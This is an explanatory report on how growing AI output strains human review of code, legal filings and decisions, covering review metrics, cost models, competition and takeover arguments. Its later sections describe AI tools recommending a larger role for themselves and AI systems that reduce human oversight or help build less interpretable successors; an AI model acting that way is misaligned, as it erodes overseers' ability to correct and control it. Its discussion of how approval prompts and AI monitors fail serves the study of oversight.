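# Pressure to thin human review as AI output grows

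## What it means for a person to check every AI output

Companies, law firms and public bodies use AI systems to write computer code, letters, legal briefs and decisions on claims. Most arrangements for doing this safely have a person check the work before it takes effect. But people read more slowly than machines write, and the volume keeps growing. The AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Many observers therefore expect organizations to stop checking everything and to rely on samples, occasional checks and review by other AI systems. Whether they are right depends partly on what "checking" means, because people use the word for very different amounts of attention.

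An "output" here is one unit of AI work that can take effect by itself, such as a code change, a letter, a claim decision or a command. "Tool AI" proposes or informs and leaves action to a person. An "agent" takes a series of actions toward a goal without approval of each one. Some researchers make finer distinctions. Feng and colleagues proposed five roles for the user, ranging from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried those roles in a pilot survey of developers, but participants found them hard to interpret, so the researchers used a simple five-point scale of autonomy instead. The division between tool AI and agents is cruder but sufficient here, though a single product can act as either.

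### Three tools that rely on a human check

GitHub, a service where many software teams keep their code, sells a code assistant called Copilot. When a developer gives Copilot a task, it writes the changes and submits them as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase that someone reviews before merging it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says to check the pull request thoroughly before merging. If a project requires approvals, approval from the developer who asked for the work does not count, so another reviewer has to approve. By default, the project's automated workflows, some of which have access to passwords and other secrets, do not run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button to allow them. Copilot is an agent while it works on its own copy of the code, but it is tool AI with respect to the main codebase, because a person decides what goes in.

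A lawyer who drafts a court filing with a chatbot works under a looser arrangement. The software does not require the lawyer to approve its output, but the lawyer takes responsibility for checking it by signing the filing. Rule 11 of the US federal civil procedure rules requires attorneys to make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" into facts and legal contentions before they file. The US District Court for the District of Delaware restated this duty in a 2026 case about AI errors in a brief. England and Wales may adopt something similar. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), proposes that statements of case, which set out a party's claim or defense, need no further AI rule if they bear the name of the legal representative who takes professional responsibility for them. The law firm Weightmans, in *Civil Justice Council signals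 pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*, did not expect the final report until later in 2026.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can edit files and run commands on a developer's own machine. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Each prompt shows the proposed action and the user's options. This is a clear example of a tool that relies on a person's approval for safety. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this arrangement as one that "keeps users safe" but leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place (*Auto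 mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Manual mode remains available.

In all three arrangements, the tool produces a lot of output quickly, and a person is meant to check whether a change breaks something else, a cited case exists, or a command deletes the wrong folder. A fairly high error rate is then tolerable because the person should catch errors before they do harm, and the argument that such tools are safe depends on this. The means of enforcement differ. GitHub can withhold the merge until a reviewer approves, Claude Code waits for an answer, and a court punishes the signer afterwards. All three secure a person's consent, but none measures whether the person examined anything.

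### Full review and its four conditions

Full review means that a competent person examines every output before it takes effect, with enough care to catch serious faults. The reviewer must also have the power to stop an output.

Coverage is the share of outputs that a person looks at before they take effect. If a team merges 200 pull requests in a week and people look at 150 of them first, coverage is 75%. The figure depends on what counts as an output. An assistant may run dozens of commands while making a code change, and a command that deletes data or reads a password can leave no trace in the finished code, so a team can review all of its code but very few of the commands. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers. Of those who said they carefully read all or nearly all of the AI's code, 61% also said they often let some kind of agent action through without examining it closely. That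 percentage is rough because the sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and the developers reported their own habits.

Depth is how thoroughly a person examines an output under review. A person can read an output in full without examining it thoroughly, as happened in the patent case *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026). In February 2026 the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that five attorneys in the case had violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented legal authority. The lead attorney had never looked at the documents. The local counsel had read both drafts in full on the day they were due, but no citation stood out to him and he checked none. One of the cited cases, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, does not exist, and its docket number belongs to a Social Security appeal over which the same judge had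 presided. A reader can find such a fault only by looking the case up. Depth therefore depends on the kind of fault, since a reading thorough enough to expose a weak argument may not catch an invented citation.

The reviewer must also be competent enough to recognize a fault when looking at it. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, quoted by the Civil Justice Council, warns that people without a lawyer rarely have the skills to verify what a chatbot tells them about the law. Yet one magistrate judge's guidelines, *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, 2026), say that such a person certifies "reasonable inquiry" by filing a document, just as an attorney does. Experts in one part of a system can also be novices in another. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman,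 Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed its target problem but introduced a new fault in how users view their mail, which the team noticed only after the change had gone in.

Review depends as much on what reviewers are shown as on what they know. Approval prompts generally show commands rather than their effects on files, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that technical users can judge a raw command, while other users typically have to guess.

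Finally, the reviewer must be able to stop the output in time. The output has to wait for the review, and the reviewer has to be free to refuse it. Organizations can weaken that freedom without changing the software. One of the developers told Newman and colleagues, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review."

The catch rate is the probability that a review finds a fault when there is one. Review capacity is the number of outputs that the available people can examine at a given depth in a given time, so the same staff can review fewer outputs if they examine each one in more depth. If faulty outputs are as likely to be reviewed as sound ones, the share of faults that review stops is coverage (the share of outputs reviewed) multiplied by the catch rate.

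Suppose an office uses AI to draft 1,000 letters, 20 of which contain a serious fault, and its readers catch 60% of the faults in what they read. They stop 12 of the faulty letters and miss 8 if they read every letter, but if they read only half, they stop 6 and 14 go out. The same number go out if the readers look at every letter but hurry and their catch rate drops to 30%, even though the office's coverage figure would still be 100%.

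### What can stand in for full review

Sampling means reviewing outputs chosen at random. Because the choice is random, an office that finds faults in 5 of 100 sampled letters can estimate the fault rate in the whole batch, including the letters nobody read, with a margin of error. A spot check means reviewing outputs chosen by judgment or convenience, such as those that look odd or are on top of the pile. It may well find more faults per hour than sampling, but it can't be used to estimate the fault rate in the whole batch.

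The names given to checks do not always match what the checkers do. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI laboratories, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI help, and halt the work if they cannot. They call the approach sampling-based, but in this report's terms it is a spot check of people's understanding, because the auditors pick an important component, experiment or modification.

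In AI-assisted review, an AI system summarizes, comments on or ranks outputs and a person makes the decision, whereas in automated review an AI system's verdict lets an output through with no person deciding. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a product that does both. Each Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, which has no effect under the project's merge rules. An administrator can also turn on a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot submit an approval that counts toward the required number. In a project that requires one approval, a change can then satisfy the rule without any human reviewer.

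AI assistance most easily becomes automation when the AI ranks what to review. Among 996 developers who answered a question from Newman and colleagues, 25% used AI to prioritize changes within a pull request and 13% to prioritize between pull requests. This is still AI-assisted review if the person reads everything in the suggested order, but a person who reads only the top of the list and approves the rest unread has left the decision on the rest to the ranking.

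### Hard cases

An approval is silent when the reviewer clicks "approve" and writes nothing. It meets the coverage condition if the reviewer opened the change, but it may not meet the depth condition, because a careful reading that found no fault leaves the same record as a reflex click. A high approval rate doesn't show which of the two happened. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign of habit, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. There is some reason to suspect shallow review at the company that Newman and colleagues studied, where 35% of respondents said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

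One click that approves fifty items doesn't cover every item unless the person looked at all fifty first. Often they couldn't have, because the items did not exist yet. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that Copilot's command-line version and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, let users approve a single action or grant permission for a session or longer. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Approving a plan is a milder version of this, because the person reviews the plan but not the steps that follow. People do seem to read plans more carefully, though. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission requests.

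Reading a summary in place of the output also fails on coverage, because the person examines a different text and cannot check what it omits. Using a summary as a guide while reading the output itself is ordinary AI-assisted review. The two practices are hard to separate in survey data. In the same sample of 996 developers, 79% used AI to understand a pull request and guide their review, which could describe either practice.

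Running the tests without reading the code is less clear-cut. A developer who sees only that the tests passed has looked at a report about the change, so coverage fails. Starting the program and trying it out does count as examining the output, but the check is weak on depth because it exposes only the faults that the trial triggers. The faulty mail change is of a type that the interviewees said can pass its tests. If the AI system also wrote the tests, they may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

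Review after release can be deep, competent and complete, but it cannot stop the output in time, and by definition it adds nothing to coverage. However, it can be hard to say when an output takes effect. Claude Code has a setting that lets the assistant edit files in the working folder without asking, for users who would rather review the changes "after the fact". If an edit will later go into a pull request, reading it afterwards is early enough, because nothing has reached the main codebase. The same setting also lets the assistant delete files in that folder without asking, and if a deleted file had no backup, the review comes too late.

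### The forecast in three claims

The forecast is that AI output will grow faster than review capacity, that organizations will respond by reviewing less, and that whatever replaces full review will catch fewer serious faults. Any of these three claims could be false even if the other two are true.

The claim about volume would fail if review capacity grew as fast as AI output, through hiring or better aids for reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as the company's Claude models generate it. Cost is the main limit on review capacity.

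"Reviewing less" can mean reviewing fewer outputs, reviewing each one less thoroughly, or both. An organization could instead slow its output to the pace of its reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that both coverage and written comments by human reviewers declined at a software company whose technical chief had ordered a doubling of output. Organizations disagree on whether to resist this decline. The company StrongDM instructs its coding agents that humans must not review code, while OWASP, a security group, and Debian, a free operating system project, require human review of every pull request.

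Whether a substitute for full review catches fewer faults depends on the comparison. Almost any substitute will look worse than full review as defined above, because that definition already includes enough care to catch serious faults. The substitute may still catch more than hurried people do. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The size of the gap should be treated with caution, because Anthropic sells the product and the testers worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk.

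## Why reading everything stops paying as output grows

Suppose a team has 10 reviewers, each with 2 hours a day for review, and a proper reading of one output takes 20 minutes. Together they can do 60 reviews a day. If the team produces 40 outputs a day, they can read everything and have time left over. Then AI tools raise production to 124 a day. The team adds five reviewers, which brings it to 90 reviews a day, but that is only 73% of the outputs. The general rule is:

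maximum coverage = total reviewer time ÷ (number of outputs × minutes per output)

The rule holds for a fixed depth of review, and coverage cannot exceed 100%. The example's numbers are invented, but each reviewer's load roughly doubles, from 4 outputs a day to just over 8, and the load also roughly doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same limit to patent offices, courts and scientific journals. When the work exceeds the time available, coverage or depth has to fall. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reports signs that depth has fallen at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, but reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, so this is only weak evidence that depth fell.

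The 15 reviewers in the example could read all 124 outputs if each spent 2 hours and 45 minutes a day on review instead of 2 hours, and AI tools that write drafts free up the time people used to spend writing. If the reviewers did nothing else for 8 hours a day, they could read 360. So full review becomes unattractive well before it becomes impossible. In peer review, the time available can also shrink, because reviewers are volunteers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, assumes reviewers give more time when they expect it to contribute more to science. AI may lower that expectation by making weak papers harder to screen out.

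In Gan's formula, the share of outputs that get checked is the share software can check, plus the remaining share multiplied by the fraction of it that people have time to check. If software can check 20% and people have time for half of the rest, the total is 60%. If volume doubles, the total falls to 40%. If software can check everything, volume makes no difference. The formula covers only checking capacity, not how many faults the unchecked outputs contain.

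### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering. It says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a step takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives an example in which writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. An AI that writes it 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. Even writing it instantly would make the job only 1.25 times faster, because the other 80% of the work takes as long as before.

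Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing other people's code, according to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026). If AI made everything else instant and each change took as long to review as before, developers could produce at most about 7 to 10 times as much. Anthropic may already be close to that limit. According to its report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity, but the extra lines still add to the reading. A developer who spent an eighth of the week on review in 2024 would need the entire week to read 8 times as much at the same pace. Unless Anthropic's engineers used to spend far less time on review than is typical, they must now be reading faster, reading a smaller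 share of the code or leaving some of it to software. Anthropic does have an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they merge.

Bodkin and colleagues quote this essay's prediction that human review "will become the bottleneck". Later in the essay, the company writes that at Anthropic "human code review has become a new bottleneck", and it describes this as a sign of Amdahl's law. This is the company's own observation, and it gives no data on review times. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analyzed blog posts and Reddit threads for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and found that developers elsewhere disagree about whether review is the bottleneck.

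Review time also limits the gains from AI outside software. The paper on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, reports a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once an expert reviews the work and redoes what fails. OpenAI announced the test with the claim that AI models can complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review time would limit GPT-5 to a speedup of 3.6 times even if every draft were correct.

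Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work done one step after another. In real teams, someone can review one change while an AI system writes the next. Teams may also use the extra speed to take on more work instead of finishing sooner, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) identifies as the standard counterpoint to Amdahl's law. The law is therefore a poor guide to how much an organization can gain from AI. But the extra work doesn't help reviewers, because it gives them more to read.

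### Whether better AI shortens each review

However, reviews may not keep taking 20 minutes, because AI systems can explain a change, point to the parts that matter and flag likely mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from the idea that confirming a specific error can be easier than discovering one. Its system, OSVerify, proposes specific errors in a piece of work and then repeatedly tests whether each is real, so that experts have fewer false alarms to read. The researchers used it to find errors in published papers, and the papers' authors confirmed them.

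A tool that points out errors saves the most time when there is an error to find. When it finds none, the reviewer must still decide whether to look for one, and if errors are rare, this will usually be the case. A tool can also help by giving a confidence level for each output, so that reviewers can start with the doubtful ones. Without that, they have nothing to prioritize by. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool's commercial value depends on how much of its output a person must still inspect, rather than on its accuracy.

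Naito doubts that more accurate AI would reduce the work of review much. He divides that work into identifying what kind of statement an output is, judging it, and responding to it, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. He expects only the judging to take less work as AI improves, partly because reviewers check less when errors are rare. Responses could take more time in total, because a more accurate system produces more outputs that people accept and have to act on. This is plausible, but Naito has not measured any of it.

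Naito also calculates how long a one-off improvement delays the point at which reviewers fall behind. If the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. His conclusion that reviewers eventually fall behind depends on the load growing by a percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount. He shows that if capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the load, reviewers never fall behind. So for the objection to succeed, AI has to keep shortening reviews as fast as it increases output. It might do so for work that software can test, such as code with a precise specification, but it is harder to see how it would for a legal argument or a decision about someone's benefits. Naito also limits his argument to institutions that anyone can send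 work to, whereas a company can decide how much its own AI tools produce.

### When a review is worth its cost

Even if an organization could read everything, doing so might not be worth the money. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains a serious fault, *s* the chance that a review catches the fault, and *L* the loss the organization bears if the fault gets through. A review prevents an average loss of *p* × *s* × *L*, so it pays for itself if that amount exceeds its cost.

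Suppose a review costs $40 and catches 60% of serious faults, and a serious fault that gets through costs the organization $10,000. The review breaks even when about 0.67% of outputs have a serious fault, because 0.0067 × 0.6 × $10,000 is about $40. If 2% of outputs are faulty, each review prevents $120 of losses on average. If the AI improves and only 0.5% are faulty, each review prevents $30 of losses and costs more than it saves.

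Now suppose that volume rises from 1,000 outputs to 10,000 over the same period. There used to be 20 faulty outputs, of which reviewers caught 12 and missed 8. Now there are 50. Reviewing all the outputs would cost $400,000 and catch 30 faults, which would save $300,000. The organization is therefore $100,000 better off if it stops reviewing. If it does, all 50 faults get through, up from 8, even though the AI has become four times as reliable.

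Delay is also a cost of review. If waiting for a reviewer costs another $20 per output, the break-even fault rate rises to 1%. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a software product entirely with the company's Codex agents. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests over five months, and human review was optional. Lopopolo writes that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive," but that this approach would be irresponsible for a team with low output. High output explains why waiting was expensive, but corrections were probably cheap because the product was an internal beta with a few hundred users. A team producing payroll software at the same speed could not count on cheap corrections.

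Monperrus makes the general case for ending mandatory human review of code. He argues that the cost-benefit calculation "has flipped" because AI reviewers leave fewer and fewer faults for people to find, while human review costs as much as ever. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code where the law requires a named person to be accountable. Those exceptions make sense under the break-even rule because *p* or *L* is high in those cases. However, he presents no new data and doesn't estimate *p*, *s* or *L* for any organization, so his claim that human review of routine changes is no longer worth its cost is a judgment.

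Firms can also easily get *p* wrong. *The Checking Problem* reports on a model that was right 92.7% of the time across all the tasks tested but only 31.9% of the time at reconciling statements. A firm that used the average to decide what to review would badly underestimate how many of its reconciliations were wrong. A firm that has stopped reviewing also doesn't find out when *p* changes.

### When reviewers choose how hard to look

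So far we have assumed that each review takes a fixed amount of time and catches a fixed share of faults, but in practice people can check a little or a lot. Lijo models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend checking each AI draft. In his example, a fault takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but takes up 600 minutes of someone's time if it gets through. Checking is then worth starting only if more than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. If so, the worker keeps checking until the chance that an undetected fault remains drops to 0.85%.

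If 10% of drafts are faulty, this worker checks each one for about 12 minutes. If 2% are faulty, the worker checks each for 4 minutes. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with a fault, so if volume grows tenfold, ten times as many faulty drafts go out. Better AI lowers that share only once it is good enough that the worker stops checking. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find faults, and under other assumptions the share drifts up or down.

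Overconfidence makes things worse. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft, but dealing with the extra faults turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer also tended to check either everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change. People may behave differently, but *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models a worker who chooses whether to use AI and how hard to check it, also concludes that abrupt switches are a general feature of work where checking takes effort.

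### Losses that fall on outsiders

The organization often bears only part of the loss from a fault. If an insurer wrongly rejects a claim, most of the harm may fall on the customer. Suppose that each fault in the earlier example costs the organization $10,000 and outsiders another $90,000. For society, a $40 review is worthwhile when more than about 0.07% of outputs are faulty, but the organization breaks even at 0.67%. With 10,000 outputs and a 0.5% fault rate, full review would cost $400,000 and prevent $3 million of harm. Only $300,000 of that harm would have fallen on the organization, so it wouldn't do the review.

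In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating each task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Companies automate a task when AI is cheaper than human labor, and they can afford to verify it when the cost is below a "verification budget", the most they would pay for safety on that task. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, they argue, releasing unverified work becomes "privately rational", and some of the harm falls on everyone else. They call this the "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that the party causing it does not pay).

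They predict that the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify will widen, but their core model largely assumes this. In the model, more computing power makes automation cheaper but doesn't reduce the cost of verification, which depends on wages, human experience and how long it takes for the truth to come out. Better tools for reviewers can reduce that cost, but institutions must choose to invest in them. Anyone who expects AI to make review much cheaper can therefore reject the prediction without finding a mistake in the mathematics.

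Another assumption is that verification costs rise in proportion to how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, because the reviewer is responsible in the meantime. This fits the paper's example of a venture capital investment, which may take years to succeed or fail, but it fits contracts less well, since a lawyer can find many of the faults on the day of signing. The core model also keeps the verification budget fixed, although in the break-even calculation the amount worth spending on review falls as AI improves. The model therefore leaves out a further reason for companies to stop reviewing.

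The argument about outsiders depends only on the organization bearing less than the full loss. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the example, full review would be worthwhile even at a 0.5% fault rate if the organization had to pay the full $100,000 for each fault.

### What an organization can do

The team of 15 reviewers with 124 outputs a day has six basic options, which it can combine.

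| Response | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Hire | 21 reviewers instead of 15 |
| Slow production | At most 90 outputs a day |
| Make outputs smaller | 27% less to read in total |
| Read less of each | About 14.5 minutes per output instead of 20 |
| Read fewer | 34 outputs a day go out unread |
| Automate | Software decides on 34 outputs a day |

If it does none of these, and outputs wait until someone reads them, the queue grows by 34 a day and reaches 680 after 20 working days. The programmer Armin Ronacher described this problem in *The Final Bottleneck* in February 2026: "if input grows faster than throughput, you have an accumulating failure." His example was the open-source project OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Some changes wait so long that they become too outdated to merge.

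Hiring more reviewers works as long as there are competent people to hire. Gan, like Catalini and colleagues, worries that there will be fewer of them, because people learn to judge work by doing it and AI is taking over the tasks that juniors learn from. Gan notes that any shortage would take years to appear and that nobody has yet tested the prediction.

Making outputs smaller helps only if it reduces the total amount to read. Splitting one long change into four short ones may make each easier to understand, but it leaves the same amount of code to read. Reading less of each output has a drawback too. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

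Ronacher sees the main choice as slowing production or giving in. When one stage becomes dramatically faster, he wrote, "you need to throttle input", as the open-source project Pi does by automatically closing pull requests from people it doesn't trust. But an organization that slows production loses some of the speed it bought AI tools to get, and its competitors may not slow down. Giving in, as Ronacher describes it, means that machines write the code and other machines review it "for humans to rubber stamp in the morning." He doesn't say which approach will prevail.

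Monperrus would welcome much of this second future. Ronacher finds it unappealing because he thinks a machine cannot be held responsible for its work, so people have to be able to understand that work. If he is right, AI reviewers could take over the search for faults, but a person would still have to answer for the result and would need time to read it.

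## How competition pushes organizations to review less

Many people expect competition to wear human review down, even in firms that would prefer to keep it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Thinner review makes a firm faster or cheaper.
2. Customers, investors and managers notice speed before they notice a drop in quality.
3. The harm from missed faults arrives late or falls on other people.
4. Firms that keep full review therefore lose ground or copy their rivals.

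### Where the steps hold

Reviewing less saves time at first, but a firm that misses many faults can end up slower than one that reviews, since in Lijo's example a missed fault takes up far more time than a check. But the advantage of skipping review grows as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose developers spend 12.5% of their time on review, the middle of the range that Monperrus gives. Without AI, a firm that drops review can produce 1.14 times as much as one that keeps it. If AI makes everything else ten times faster and each review takes as long as before, the firm that drops review can produce 2.4 times as much. These figures overstate the advantage because they ignore the time lost to missed faults, but they show why a firm might ignore a careless rival now and worry about the same rival later.

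The second step seems right about managers, who can count merged changes every day but may not learn of a fault for months. Outsiders know even less. But customers and employees do learn which firms are careful, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on this for what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also calls the race to the bottom "very real". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to seem a good cultural fit. The mechanism also works best for practices that recruits can see from outside, and they can't see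 how closely reviewers read.

Harm varies widely in how soon it appears and who suffers it. When Amazon's website and shopping app failed in early March 2026, customers could not check out, and Amazon was losing sales within minutes. By contrast, an applicant whose benefits claim is wrongly rejected may never find out why. Competition is therefore likely to thin review least where failures are fast, public and expensive for the firm, and most where they harm outsiders who cannot trace the cause.

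Contrary to the last step's assumption, many slower or more expensive firms survive because review is a small part of the price, customers pay for the assurance, or the law requires review from every firm in the market.

### A two-firm game

The steps fit together in a simple game where two firms each choose between full and thinner review. The payoffs below are invented, with Firm A's listed first and Firm B's second, and higher is better.

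| | Firm B reviews fully | Firm B thins review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A reviews fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A thins review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Firm B reviews fully, Firm A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by thinning. If Firm B thins, Firm A gets 1 by reviewing fully and 2 by thinning. Thinning is better for Firm A in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to Firm B, so both firms thin and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both reviewed fully.

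Now suppose that liability or lost customers take 2 away from every payoff for thinning:

| | Firm B reviews fully | Firm B thins review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A reviews fully | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Firm A thins review | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Firm A now gets 3 instead of 2 by reviewing fully when Firm B does, and 1 instead of 0 when Firm B thins its review. Reviewing fully is now the dominant strategy, so both firms do it and get 3.

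Any penalty above 1 has this effect if it is certain and applies to both firms. If courts and customers trace the harm back to the firm only half the time, a penalty of 2 averages 1, and the firm has no reason to prefer either choice. If only Firm A faces the penalty, Firm A reviews fully and gets 1, while Firm B thins its review and gets 4. Firm A is then worse off than when neither firm faced a penalty and both got 2. The same happens to a firm that promises on its own to keep full review.

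Firms that compete repeatedly can also keep each other reviewing fully. Suppose each firm reviews fully until the other thins its review, then thins its own forever. A firm that thins first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so it does better to keep reviewing fully if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Outsiders can't easily see how much of its output a firm reviews, and it is even harder for them to see how carefully the firm reviews it.

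The game also assumes that firms do worse when they all thin review than when they all keep it, which many advocates of thinner review deny. If AI output is so reliable that most reviews cost more than they save, the payoff when both firms thin review might be 4 each. Competition would then push firms toward a choice that benefits them, though perhaps not the outsiders who bear part of the harm.

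### Why tools might lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen responds to a proposal to make AI safe by restricting it to tools, so that people approve and carry out every action. He thinks this arrangement is unstable because agents will outcompete tools by being more economically useful and more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law. If human oversight takes up half the time of each decision a high-frequency trading algorithm makes, improving the algorithm can never make decisions more than twice as fast, which Gwern calls "a crippling disadvantage". The better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person, even if the replacement is worse in other respects.

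Gwern adds that people who stay in the loop may stop contributing anything. His best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by picking among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting mistakes by the opposing program's human partner, including misclicks. Gwern also expects users to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. A tool can then become an agent in practice, with no change to the software, because the person approves whatever it proposes.

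The second argument is that systems learn and reason better when they can act. They can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

The economic argument matters much more for human review, because a system can choose its own training data and decide how long to think, and still wait for a person to check its answer. Review delays only the actions that take effect outside the system, and Gwern's examples of harmful delay come from unusual settings. High-frequency trading depends mostly on speed. Every chess game ends with an undisputed result, so players could find out that the human was making things worse. A law firm with a filing due in three weeks gains little by skipping an afternoon of checking,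 and may not learn for months whether the checking helped. Organizations can also require approval for only some actions. A trading firm, for example, can let its software act alone within fixed limits on what it may buy.

Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there." This claim is weaker than the claim that tools must lose, and more convincing.

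Gwern's reading list includes the main published alternative, K. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler objects to modeling advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals, and would instead look at how developers produce AI systems and what services those systems provide. In a talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) argued that AI systems which already outperform people on some tasks are a better guide than extrapolation from human thinking. By Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency. Even if he is right, human review could still decline, because a narrow service that translates contracts or resets passwords can run without anyone's approval.

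*Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI tool may recommend giving itself a larger role even without market pressure. When someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal, that plan makes good use of everything the person controls, including the AI itself. The person can refuse, but a firm already worried about its rivals might not.

### Whether competition selects for handing over control

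Some researchers argue more broadly that competition favors handing control to AI systems even if nobody wants that result. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection operates wherever systems compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic toward others. He therefore expects the most successful AI agents to have undesirable traits, and warns that humanity could lose control of its future if those agents are also more intelligent than people.

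An AI system can be "selfish" in this sense without a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts AI systems as selfish if they help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because this reduces human control. It also describes strong pressures to replace people with AI and reduce human oversight. By the same logic, skipping review could spread simply because firms that do it grow faster and others imitate them.

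In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that current trends and incentives could cause people to lose influence over the main systems of society, even if AI never advances suddenly or becomes hostile. A claims officer who approves AI decisions without reading them is a small example of how this might happen, because the officer keeps the formal power to refuse but no longer uses it.

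The weakness of selection arguments is that selection favors whatever the environment rewards. Buyers, insurers, courts and regulators are part of a firm's environment, and if they punish unreviewed work, selection favors firms that review, as in the second table above. Unlike the environments in which animals evolved, this one includes people who can foresee a bad outcome and change the rules. A defender of the argument could answer that those people compete too, since governments want their own AI industries to win. Still, the argument can show at most the direction of change, not whether review will thin in two years or in fifty.

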